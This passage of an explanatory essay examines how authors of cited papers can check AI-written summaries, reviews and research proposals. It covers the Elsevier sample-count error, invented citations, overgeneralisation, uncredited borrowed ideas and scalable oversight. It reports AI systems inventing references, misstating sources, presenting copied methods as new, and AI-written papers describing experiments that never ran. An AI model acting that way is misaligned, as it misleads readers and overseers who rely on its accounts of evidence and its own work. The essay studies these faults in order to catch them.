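# Asking Source Authors to Check AI-Generated Scientific Claims

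## What a source author can check in an AI-generated claim

AI systems now write summaries, literature reviews and research proposals that draw on published papers, sometimes thousands of them. One way to find errors in these texts is to ask the people who wrote the papers. A researcher can often judge a sentence about their own study in a few minutes, while the intended reader may be unable to judge it. Scholars first proposed this check as a remedy for careless citation by humans, well before AI systems wrote such texts.

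In September 2024, doctoral student Madison Williams-Hoffman published her first peer-reviewed article as lead author, in an Elsevier journal. Williams-Hoffman and colleagues (2024) found plutonium and americium in seabed sediment around the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia, where Britain tested nuclear weapons in the 1950s. They took 11 samples, divided ten into 50 batches for analysis and kept the last as a control, for a total of 51 measurements. Times Higher Education reported in *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) that Williams-Hoffman came across an AI-generated question-and-answer box below the abstract on the publisher's page in March 2025. According to the box, the study rested on three measurements. The AI system had apparently confused her methods with those of earlier research she cited.

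Three measurements could not have supported the paper's conclusions, and Williams-Hoffman said she would "toss" a paper in her field that had so few. A visitor who read only the abstract and the box had no reason to doubt the number, because the abstract does not give the sample count. Nobody had told Williams-Hoffman about the box, so she did not know how long it had been there. It took her several weeks and many messages to get the number corrected. Elsevier then deleted the whole section, again without telling her. A colleague who studies bushfires complained about similar mistakes in a summary of his own paper, but the journal's editorial department never answered him.

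Elsevier's spokeswoman replied that the box was part of a short trial "with human oversight", was labelled as AI-generated, and came with links to the sources and an invitation to rate the answers. In effect, this leaves readers to check the answers. Nobody had asked Williams-Hoffman to check this one, though she could see the error immediately.

She is the *source author*, a person who wrote a paper that an AI-generated text cites, summarises or draws on. The box is a small *AI synthesis*, a text in which an AI system summarises, combines or builds on published research. The sentence about three measurements is a *claim*, a single checkable statement tied to one or more sources. It failed on *fidelity*, which is how well a claim matches its source, not whether the source is right. If Elsevier had sent her the sentence and asked whether it represented her work correctly, that would have been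 a *consultation*.

### Five faults

How useful it is to consult a source author depends on what is wrong with the claim. The crudest error is citing a source that doesn't exist. In May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" commission published a report on childhood illness with more than 500 citations. A Washington Post review, published in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, found the string "oaicite" in some of the web addresses, a sign of AI use. For *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, reporters at the news site NOTUS wrote to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes about a paper on adolescent anxiety that the commission credited to her, and she replied that she had not written it.

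Authors know all of their own work, including what was never published. A journal editorial credited a nonexistent paper to Skrentny, a scholar in San Diego. He told Retraction Watch, for *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, that he had never even submitted an article to the journal in question, which is something no index records. Still, a search is usually enough to show that a paper doesn't exist. In the NOTUS case, reporters looked up the journal issue and found no such article in it. Searches mislead mainly when an invented title has spread. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript that cited a paper he never wrote. A web search then found the same title in a different journal, with a co-author added, but Williamson already knew that both citations were false.

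Some invented papers have no author to ask. NOTUS could find no sign that the first author of one cited study on ADHD drugs was a real researcher in the field, and Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on made-up researchers, with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who appear in the academic record. There are also too many invented citations to ask about each one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports 146,932 of them for 2025 in just four collections of papers. It makes little sense to ask authors whether a paper exists when a database can answer that, so the search should come first.

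The author has more to add when the source is real but the claim misreports it. The commission cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician on that review, told NOTUS that the team had not looked at psychotherapy and had only compared antidepressants with each other and with placebo. Mariana Figueiro, whose study the commission used in a passage on children's sleep, pointed out that her subjects were college students and said she had more relevant papers to offer. An outsider can find such errors too, but it takes time to confirm that a long paper doesn't cover something, and McKenzie knew without looking.

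Whether a claim misreports a paper, though, depends on the published text. The NOTUS reporters used the published figures to catch another error, a wrong span of years for a rise in antipsychotic prescriptions. If an author remembers a study differently from how the paper describes it, a claim that follows the paper is still faithful.

Overgeneralisation is harder to spot because the claim is nearly right. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models, the newest from early 2025, with the original texts. They looked for shifts from a quantified result to a statement about a whole category, from past tense to present, and from description to recommendation. In one example, researchers testing the diabetes drug dulaglutide had concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg beat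 placebo in controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks among youths with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such youths. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks, the comparison with placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the word "safe".

A reader who compares the claim with the paper can see that a limit on the finding has been dropped, but the author also knows why the limit was there. The commission credited Harold Farber, a lung specialist, with a nonexistent paper on asthma drugs. He had done similar research, but he told NOTUS that its results could not support the commission's national conclusion because his data came from one Medicaid programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015. Not every author will be as strict. Peters and Chin-Yee point to earlier studies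 in which scientists often claimed more than their findings supported, and an author who wants a result to hold everywhere may approve a sentence that the paper does not support. Having run one trial also does not settle whether the broader statement is true, since other trials may support it.

A claim can also match its source and still be false. In early 2024, a team in Sweden invented a disease, bixonimania, and posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine. Chatbots still treated the disease as real. Osmanovic Thunström, the researcher behind the test, told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a chatbot would consider conjunctivitis and allergies, ask about screen time, and then suggest bixonimania.

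Those answers would have passed a check that only compared them with their source, since the preprints did describe the disease. Here the authors knew the preprints were false because they had deliberately written them that way. Usually, a source that is wrong contains an honest mistake. Its author may know of a failed replication or an error found since, or may know of neither and have a reputation to defend. The author is one of several experts who can judge whether a finding is true, and has a stake in the answer. In their own test, Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as the standard and did not assess whether its conclusions were warranted. Consulting an author is likewise more reliable for checking whether a claim matches the source than for checking whether the source is right.

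Source authors can recognise their own ideas when an AI system uses them without credit. In 1977, J. Scott Armstrong and T. S. Overton published a way to correct surveys for people who never answer. It assumes that these people resemble late responders more than early ones, and it estimates their answers by extending the trend from early to late responses, provided that experts expected a bias in the same direction. If an AI system presented this procedure as a new idea in a research proposal, in different vocabulary and without a reference, most readers would not notice. Armstrong and Overton would recognise it at once, and would probably know who else had worked on it. They could not tell from the similarity whether the system had drawn on their paper, a textbook or neither, and they should not decide alone how much similarity amounts to plagiarism. Without a reference, someone would also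 have to guess whom to ask before any of this could be checked.

### Why this is a form of oversight

Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told PolitiFact in May 2025 that without disclosure or verification, readers cannot know whether such a text is based on real evidence. This is also true for expert readers when a synthesis crosses several fields. AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work no single person can check.

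Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the fact that a specialist who cannot solve a problem can often rule out one answer to it. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has and still be sure that it is not heart disease. In their set-up each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question they pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's answer is the right one. Most replies are "no". When an AI system gets such a question wrong, it hits the ruled-out answer with a chance of 1/(K − 1), since any of the K − 1 wrong answers is equally likely to be the one ruled out. So if q is the share of these questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, its accuracy A follows:

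A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers (K = 4) and q at 90 percent, accuracy (A) is 70 percent, and nobody needed to know the correct answer to any of the questions. However, this method needs more replies. Matching the precision of n fully labelled questions takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, which in this example is nearly four for each labelled question.

The division of labour carries over to a literature review, but the formula does not, because a review has no fixed list of answers and no random draw of specialists. Two hundred source authors can each judge a sentence or two of a synthesis that none of them could judge as a whole. They are better placed than the cardiologist to judge fidelity, because they can confirm a claim as well as reject it. But none of them checks the reasoning that connects one paper to another. An AI system could report every paper faithfully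 and still draw a conclusion that none of the authors would accept, even though each would have approved the sentence about their own paper.

### Where the idea comes from, and three ways to do it

The proposal to ask authors also began with Armstrong's survey method. Wright and Armstrong (2008), in *Verification of Citations*, examined 50 papers that cited the 1977 article and found that 49 had reported its findings improperly. Most had run a significance test between early and late responders, which the article did not recommend, and concluded that they had no problem. None of the citing authors had asked Armstrong or Overton. The count of 49 is itself a source author's judgment, since Armstrong co-wrote the article used as the standard. Two people coded the papers independently and agreed on 94 percent of items, which suggests that the coding was reliable but does not make the standard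 independent of Armstrong.

As a remedy, they proposed that anyone who relies on an earlier finding should try to contact its authors and ask whether the citation is right, and that journal editors should require this. They tried this on their own paper. Of 12 authors they emailed, six replied, most of them usefully. One sent a list of 60 relevant references and an updated version of her own systematic review. Richard Franke, a critic of the famous Hawthorne studies of factory workers, directed them to a longer and more technical critique. Another author objected that contact details go out of date and that the practice would take up too much of researchers' time. Armstrong, who had worked this way for years, reported that some researchers refused to answer and that a few wrote back only to say they were refusing.

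Wright and Armstrong remained confident in the idea, but six replies out of 12 is too small a sample to rely on. They were also thinking of a human writer with a few central sources. An AI system can cite far more papers in much less time, and at that volume the objection about researchers' time becomes serious.

They proposed a *direct query*, in which whoever is responsible for a text writes to the source author, waits for an answer and decides what to do with it. Such queries already happen, though haphazardly. In March the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars whom an article had falsely cited, to apologise and tell them it had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore learned of a paper they had never written when a teacher asked them for a copy, as Inside Higher Ed reported in *Journal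 submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (2026).

*Public review after release* relies on source authors, or anyone else, to start the check. Once the text is published, they post criticism where other readers can see it. Wright and Armstrong suggested a similar system for omissions, in which each journal's website would have a page where people could list papers that an article had overlooked. However, the source author has to notice the text, and the publisher still decides whether to change it.

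*Open editing*, the way Wikipedia works, takes that decision away from the publisher by letting anyone who sees an error change the text. Under such a system, Williams-Hoffman could have changed the three to 51 on the day she found it, and anyone else could have changed it back.

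## A complete example: authors check AI-written research proposals for borrowed ideas

When an AI system uses an idea without credit, someone has to find the source before asking its authors about it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had experts search AI-written research documents for borrowed methods, wrote to the suspected sources' authors, and changed the scores based on their answers.

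Gupta and Pruthi were responding to a well-known 2024 comparison in which Si and colleagues asked specialists to rate research ideas about prompting language models, some written by an AI system and some by human researchers. The AI ideas scored higher for novelty and about the same for feasibility. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the comparison was uneven, because the AI system sampled many ideas and searched the literature while each human contributed one idea. Gupta and Pruthi were worried instead that reviewers who rate an idea's novelty may never look for the paper it came from. They therefore told their own experts to presume that each document had copied something and to find out what.

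### From search to verdict

The 50 documents came from two systems, both running on models from 2024. Forty were proposals from the idea generator built by Si and colleagues. Of these, 36 were new, three on each of 12 topics, and Si's team had already published the other four as examples. The generator retrieves existing papers before it writes, with instructions not to copy them or build on them. The other ten documents were papers by the AI Scientist, a tool from the company Sakana AI that generates an idea, writes and runs the code, and writes up the result.

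Twelve experts each read three of the 36 new proposals, choosing from a set of five the ones closest to their own field. Two people handled the remaining 14 documents, one of the twelve and the paper's first author, who is therefore the thirteenth expert. They scored each document from 1 to 5:

- 5: the method maps one-to-one onto the method of one or two earlier papers
- 4: a significant part of the method comes from a few earlier papers, without credit
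- 3: the method partly overlaps with earlier work
- 2: there is only a slight resemblance
- 1: the idea is completely new

An expert often spent more than an hour on one document, thinking of candidate papers, reading them and comparing the methods.

Gupta and Pruthi then emailed every document with a 4 or a 5 to the suspected source's authors. These authors had a much smaller task than the experts, since they only had to compare one document with their own paper. After they replied, 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent) still had a 4 or 5. Experts had given six more documents such a score, but no source author could be reached to confirm it. Including these six raises the share to 36 percent. In the published version, Gupta and Pruthi add that a further 32 percent of the ideas partly overlapped with earlier work. Only two documents scored as completely new.

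The same results show how the consultation itself performed. The figures in this table are derived from them.

| Stage | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searched by an expert | 50 | |
| First scored 4 or 5 | 24 | 48% of those searched |
| Answered by a source author | 18 | 75% of those first scored 4 or 5 |
| Upheld at 4 or 5 | 12 | 67% of those answered |
| Lowered to 3 or less | 6 | 33% of those answered |
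| No author reached | 6 | 25% of those first scored 4 or 5 |

The response rate here is 75 percent and the overturn rate is one third. The response rate counts documents rather than people, and when a document has several suspected sources, there are several chances of an answer.

The source authors overturned six of the experts' verdicts, but they lowered ten of the 18 scores. When a peer reviewer asked how much the scores had moved, Gupta and Pruthi reported that 33.3 percent fell by one point (six documents) and 22.2 percent fell by two or more (four documents). A cut of two or more points always takes a score below 4, so those four verdicts were overturned. The scores behind the other two overturned verdicts must have dropped from 4 to 3. The remaining four one-point cuts went from 5 to 4 and didn't change the verdict.

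Without the emails, the headline figure would have been 48 percent instead of 24. Half of that difference comes from the authors' corrections, and the other half from six documents whose source authors never answered. If those six had been upheld at the same rate as the others, that would add four documents, and the share would be 32 percent.

### One proposal and its source

Si and colleagues had published several examples, including a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which addresses how to tell when a language model's answer is unreliable. The model solves a given problem in several ways and then judges how well each line of reasoning supports the others. The results form a "resonance graph", in which each point is a line of reasoning and the strength of each connection is the support between the two it joins. An answer receives high confidence if it is central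 in the graph, with strong support from the rest.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun had described such a method in 2023, in a paper called *Generating with Confidence*. They sample m answers to the same question, measure how similar each pair is, and treat the similarities as the connections of a graph. One of their measures of confidence in an answer j is its average similarity to all the answers, itself included:

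C(j) = (w(j,1) + w(j,2) + … + w(j,m)) / m

Here w(j,i) is the similarity between answers j and i, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives four answers, three that mean the same thing and one that agrees with none of them. Each of the three gets a confidence of 3/4, and the fourth gets 1/4. The sum in this formula is also the simplest measure of how central a point in a graph is, so "resonance" and average similarity are nearly the same.

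Unlike the method of Lin and his co-authors, the proposal uses the language model itself to judge the support, and it compares lines of reasoning rather than answers. Someone has to decide whether such changes amount to a new method, and people who know why the original steps are there can do it quickly. The biggest change is in the vocabulary. One of the experts who reviewed the proposal for Si and colleagues had looked for earlier work with the same idea, found none, and singled out the graph as something they had not seen before.

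A second case went less smoothly. The opening of a Nature feature, reproduced in Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?*, reports that in January 2025 two researchers in India wrote to Byeongjun Park, who works on AI, to say that a manuscript generated by the AI Scientist relied on his published methods without crediting him. Joeran Beel, a computer scientist at the University of Siegen whom Nature interviewed for the same feature, writes on the website of his research group, ISG (2025), that Park considered the methods very close, but not identical enough to count as plagiarism. An answer like this fits a five-point scale better than a yes or no, but the final count still depends on how the scale separates a 3 from a 4.

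### Why software did not find the sources

Both systems had built-in checks meant to discard unoriginal ideas, but the borrowed ideas had passed them. According to ISG, Beel and his co-authors found that the AI Scientist's check relied on superficial keyword searches and labeled established techniques, such as micro-batching (processing training data in small portions), as new.

Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each copied the method of a single paper, so that they could test detection tools on cases where they knew the right answer. They asked two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to detect the copying, either with the source paper provided or by searching for it with Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. They also tested OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from the scientific literature, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism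 checker. None of these tools was accurate enough unless it was given the source.

So the models could compare two methods reasonably well, but the search failed. A search engine needs words or meanings that the two texts share, and a proposal about "resonance" between "reasoning paths" shares few with a paper about similarity between answers. Tools that match text have even less to match when every sentence is new. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, told Nature that copied text is often detectable but plagiarism of ideas is almost impossible to prove.

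Emailing authors doesn't solve the search problem either. The experts found all 24 suspected sources before the first email went out, spending an hour or more on each document. The source authors only took over the comparison, which is also the part that software does best. They are still worth asking, since they know more about their method than a model can get from reading the paper, but the study did not test how much they add to such a model's verdict.

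### How solid the 24 percent is

Two peer reviewers objected that experts who presume copying will tend to see it. Gupta and Pruthi replied that people who look for bugs in a program also find more of them, and that others can confirm each one afterwards. This is a fair defence of looking for copying, but a weaker defence of how it was confirmed, because a programmer can run the code and watch it fail, while an expert's judgment that an idea was copied is confirmed by another person's opinion.

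A third reviewer worried that the source authors have an interest in being credited. The reply was that nobody else knows the work as well, and that hiring an independent specialist for every topic would cost too much. The source authors lowered the scores in ten of 18 cases, which counts in their favour because people mainly seeking credit would be unlikely to do that. But the original scores came from experts who had been told to expect copying, so even mildly biased source authors could be expected to lower many of them.

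I would worry more about what Gupta and Pruthi never sent.

The two researchers sent none of the 26 documents that scored 3 or less to source authors, so the consultation could lower the total but not raise it. They call their 24 percent a lower bound, which is correct as far as missed sources go. However, the study did not measure the opposite error, how often a source author would say that an original text borrowed from their work. Reviewers suggested adding human-written papers and proposals known to be original. The researchers could have measured this error by sending some of those to source authors without saying which they were.

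It would also have given a human rate for comparison. As a substitute, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model search old peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences for complaints that would merit a 4 or 5. The rates ranged from 0.8 to 6.3 percent by conference, which works out to about 33 papers, or 3.3 percent overall. That is far below 24 percent, but the two numbers measure different things because the conference reviewers weren't asked to look for a source and no source author confirmed their complaints.

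The sample is also small. If the 50 documents are treated as a random draw, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 14 to 37 percent for the borrowing rate and about 16 to 56 percent for the overturn rate, which rests on only 18 answers. The documents weren't a random draw, though, because experts picked the proposals they knew most about. In addition, only one expert scored each of the 36 new proposals. The first author gave a 4 or 5 to six of ten documents, while everyone else gave those scores to 18 of 40. That difference could easily be chance, but it would have been better to leave the scoring to people with no stake in the result.

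### Newer systems and newer checks

The borrowing rate describes only systems from 2024. Sakana AI has since built an improved version of the AI Scientist, which produced a paper that passed human peer review, and has published an account of the project in Nature. The team also disputed the findings about its first version. According to ISG, it argued that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors commonly make. That may well be true of some of them, but the human baseline is too rough to settle the question. Whether or not the omissions are excusable, a reader who wants to know if an idea is new needs the missing references.

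Nobody appears to have repeated the full procedure on current models. In the closest study, *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated plans from newer, multi-step systems. Novelty ratings averaged 4.00 out of 5 in AI and in climate research and 3.20 in chemistry and biotechnology. But the experts again rated how new the plans seemed without searching for copied sources, the method Gupta and Pruthi had set out to improve on.

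Developers of automatic checks have meanwhile worked on improving the search for earlier work. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) introduces the Idea Novelty Checker, which collects candidate papers by keyword, by matching short passages and by similarity to known papers. It ranks the candidates twice before a language model compares them with the idea. The checker agreed with experts more often than the AI Scientist's check did. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to search the web for the closest earlier work and instructs it to try technical synonyms, which a search for "resonance" would have needed.

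*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent numbers. The researchers reworded each of 95 new papers into four disguised proposals, 380 in all, and gave every check a list of up to 20 papers that included the original. Their own check, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into its separate contributions and compares each with earlier work. It rejected 367 of the 380 copies and named the right source for 366, while rejecting only 1.5 percent of 400 ideas that researchers later took up in published work. The check from Si and colleagues rejected all 380 copies, but it doesn't help in deciding whom to email, because it also rejected 96 percent of the same 400 ideas and 359 of the copies after the researchers removed the original from the list.

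The test already includes the original among 20 papers, so it skips most of the search that had defeated the earlier tools. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed lists provide little evidence about retrieval. The same language model also both wrote and judged the disguises. Their results are much weaker when a proposal borrows one contribution rather than the whole method. For 160 papers in which a conference reviewer had pointed to an earlier paper with the same contribution, ClaimNov ranked that earlier paper first in 21 percent of cases. Choosing the paper most similar to the whole proposal did better, at 37 percent, and no check exceeded 47 percent. Some of the other papers ClaimNov ranked first may have been relevant too, but anyone who wrote only to the top-ranked paper's authors would usually have missed those whose paper the reviewer had identified.

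## Choosing which claims to send to authors

Gupta and Pruthi's experts had to find each likely source before anyone could write to its authors. A literature review names most of its sources, so it is easier to know whom to ask. But it can contain hundreds of claims, and asking about a correct one takes up an author's time for little gain. Whoever runs the check therefore first has to split the text into claims, link each to a passage in its source, and use software to settle as many as possible. They then have to rank the remaining claims by how much harm an error would do and how much the answer depends on knowledge missing from the published text.

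### Splitting and linking

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat an AI-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify. Splitting it into claims takes care because one sentence often makes several. In the AI summary of the dulaglutide trial, for instance, "effective" and "safe" need separate checks because the model added "safe" itself.

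Authors must also be able to tell which part of a sentence each reference supports. For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) asked 2,648 authors to judge a real citation of their own work. Some could not, often because several references were grouped at the end of a compound sentence and the authors couldn't tell which statement their paper was meant to support.

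Software can already find passages for the second step. *GOFlowLLM* (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for curators, the professionals who enter findings from papers into scientific databases. The tool reads papers on microRNAs, small molecules that silence genes, and follows a flowchart of yes-or-no questions to choose a standard database term for each finding. At each decision, the language model also selects a passage as evidence. The software only lets it select text that occurs in the paper, so it cannot invent a quotation. In a sample of 60 papers new to the database, curators accepted the evidence in 93 percent of cases and the final term in 87 percent. A person checking such a claim can start from one passage instead of the whole paper, and can quickly spot a badly chosen passage.

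Some claims have no passage to link to. If an AI system describes its own experiment, no outside author can confirm it, so the check has to start from the system's logs and code. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes an October 2026 preprint whose authors assessed 135 AI-written papers. Some of the 114 papers with integrity problems described experiments that never took place. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity review in 11 of 15 attempts. A conclusion drawn from several papers also has no single source author, so an expert in the field needs to check it.

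Triage cannot reveal papers that the system never found, because those papers produce no claims. Al Kalbani and colleagues had five AI tools search for 102 known articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. The best tool found 82 when it had a university library login. Much of what is missing from a synthesis may therefore be missing because the tool lacked subscription access.

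### Invented references

Checking whether a source exists is the easiest task to leave to software, but it is still necessary because language models sometimes invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders, and it invented 35 of its 176 citations (19.9 percent). The rate was 6 percent for major depressive disorder and 29 percent for body dysmorphic disorder, a less familiar topic.

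*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025 gave as sources. It counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. It found that 3 to 13 percent of the addresses had probably never existed, though a few may belong to real pages that the archive missed.

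As a remedy, Rao and colleagues gave three somewhat newer models a small program that runs this test and let the models correct their own answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it or asked for payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89 percent were live or merely blocked.

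A working link, however, is weak evidence that a citation is real. Linardon and colleagues found that 33 of the invented citations came with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, and that 21 of these led to a real but unrelated article. A checker therefore has to compare the title and authors as well, which *CiteAudit* (2026) aims to do. *CiteCheck* (2026) presents a checker that scores each citation and uses two cut-off points to sort the scores into three labels. The middle label is useful because a person can then review only the doubtful cases.

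Invented references also get into published papers. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter about them in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software scanned about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers, checked 97.1 million references against four databases, and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some papers contain several, so the share of papers with at least one was lower, at 1 in 277 in early 2026, or about 36 per 10,000. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's authors works, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

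At this scale, false alarms are the main difficulty. A check that wrongly flagged one reference in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 invented references that Topaz and colleagues reported. They put the precision of their system at 91 percent, so roughly 360 of those references may be real. The true total could still be higher because, according to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate recall (the share of invented references that the system caught) and left out references without PubMed identifiers. It is also unclear from the letter how many of the inventions came from AI, since paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, invent references too.

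Topaz told 林 (2026), in an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference because he knew that chatbots invent them. A journal editor still found one that did not exist. If a specialist who is looking for this fault can miss it, a database search is a better safeguard than careful reading.

### How often people misquote their sources

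Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "low-hanging fruit" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). He sees a bigger problem in AI-generated citations that point to real papers but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete.

People have long made this kind of mistake. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations in medical texts with their sources. A quotation here is any statement with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. The review found that 16.9 percent of the quotations were wrong. About half of the errors were major, which usually means that the source does not support the statement at all. In one case, writers made a claim about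 memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error turned "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into 42 patients.

The error rate has not improved in forty years, but it varies widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent.

Their figure comes from outside readers, but source authors gave nearly the same one. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 16.6 percent of authors said the citation of their work was not appropriate. The close match may be partly luck, since only about 2 percent of invited authors took part. In the same survey, 24.2 percent thought the citing article oversimplified their work, and 15.3 percent thought it generalised inappropriately. Of those who saw an oversimplification, 43.7 percent still considered the citation appropriate.

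### Errors in AI syntheses of real papers

The figures for AI syntheses are in different units, so they do not show whether AI systems misquote more often than people. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues in which about 30 percent of the statements that GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in its sources. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, had two models summarise the top five results for each of ten queries in a social science search engine. Three raters compared the summaries with the catalogue records and judged five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries and two of Llama 4 Scout's ten fully correct. In the rest, the models had added details that the records did not contain, guessed at how a study related to the query, given wrong study numbers or left out a result. A single error was enough to stop a summary counting as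 fully correct, so these rates look worse than a count of single claims would.

Those models are small or old by now. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested tools running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, and gave them the full text of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume. Two experts who did not know which tool had written which synthesis found the results largely accurate but short on insight. The tools were poor at judging how much an article had to say about the subject, an error that in a review would present a side remark as a finding. They recognised all 18 articles that discussed the plume in substance, but they also classed as substantive between 40 and 79 percent of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing.

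This is related to overgeneralisation, for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a more direct rate. Three of the models they tested, all from early 2025 or earlier, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

The accuracy of software that checks whether a source supports a claim depends on access to the source and the kind of claim. Rao and colleagues report that on a benchmark called MisCiteBench, such checks are nearly perfect when the software can open the source but only 66 to 80 percent accurate when the source is behind a paywall. A library login would probably close much of that gap more easily than writing to authors. The tool built by Green and colleagues was right on 47 of 50 papers for two of its three database terms, but on only 5 of 10 for the third. Most of its errors came from misattributing the results of an assay. Its average accuracy of 87 percent doesn't show this difference,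 so anyone who uses such a checker should measure its accuracy separately for each type of claim and have people review the weak types even when the software finds support.

### When a matching passage is not enough

A claim can mislead even when a passage in the source supports it. One author in the survey by Wakeling and colleagues objected to a citation that correctly reported how certain immune cells clear debris but omitted that this held only "in young settings". Another had described a strong correlation, which the citing article presented as causation. Software that looks for the best matching sentence may find one that supports nearly all of such a claim and miss a restriction stated elsewhere in the paper. A subject expert who reads the whole paper would usually notice the restriction, but the author is needed when the paper doesn't explain how much it matters.

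Software can also confuse a study with the earlier work it cites, which is apparently what went wrong in Elsevier's question-and-answer box. Papers describe other people's methods and results, so software looking for support for a claim can match it to a sentence about someone else's experiment. No one seems to have measured how often AI systems do this. The nearest human equivalent is secondary quotation, in which a writer credits a result to a paper that took it from another source. Baethge and Jergas put its rate at 5.3 percent. The source author can recognise such a mix-up immediately and often knows which paper the writer should have cited.

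Weak sources are different because the claim matches its source perfectly. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had ten specialists each write a short summary on a different clinical question. Three AI systems answered the same ten questions from PubMed abstracts. The specialists then scored summaries on topics other than their own without knowing who had written them. The human summaries averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, and those by Anthropic's Sonnet averaged 9.12. The AI summaries date from early 2025, so today's systems may do better.

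The scores left out part of what the specialists cared about. In their comments, they asked for major trials and current guidelines as sources, and warned against repeating errors "if the source was wrong". They also objected to drug doses that had been tested in a trial but that regulators had not approved. The trial's author would confirm that such a dose is reported correctly, but only a practising specialist would be able to say that it doesn't belong in advice to doctors.

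The source author is the worst person to ask about a claim from a fraudulent paper. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) identifies 17 systematic reviews that each cited at least three paper mill articles. One review cited 13 that journals had retracted. A 2023 US federal rule cited another review when it added all uterine cancers to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. Software can look up retractions, but a suspicious paper that hasn't been retracted needs an independent expert to check it.

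### Ranking the rest

Once software has done its part, one way to rank the remaining claims is to multiply three rough estimates:

priority = p × h × a

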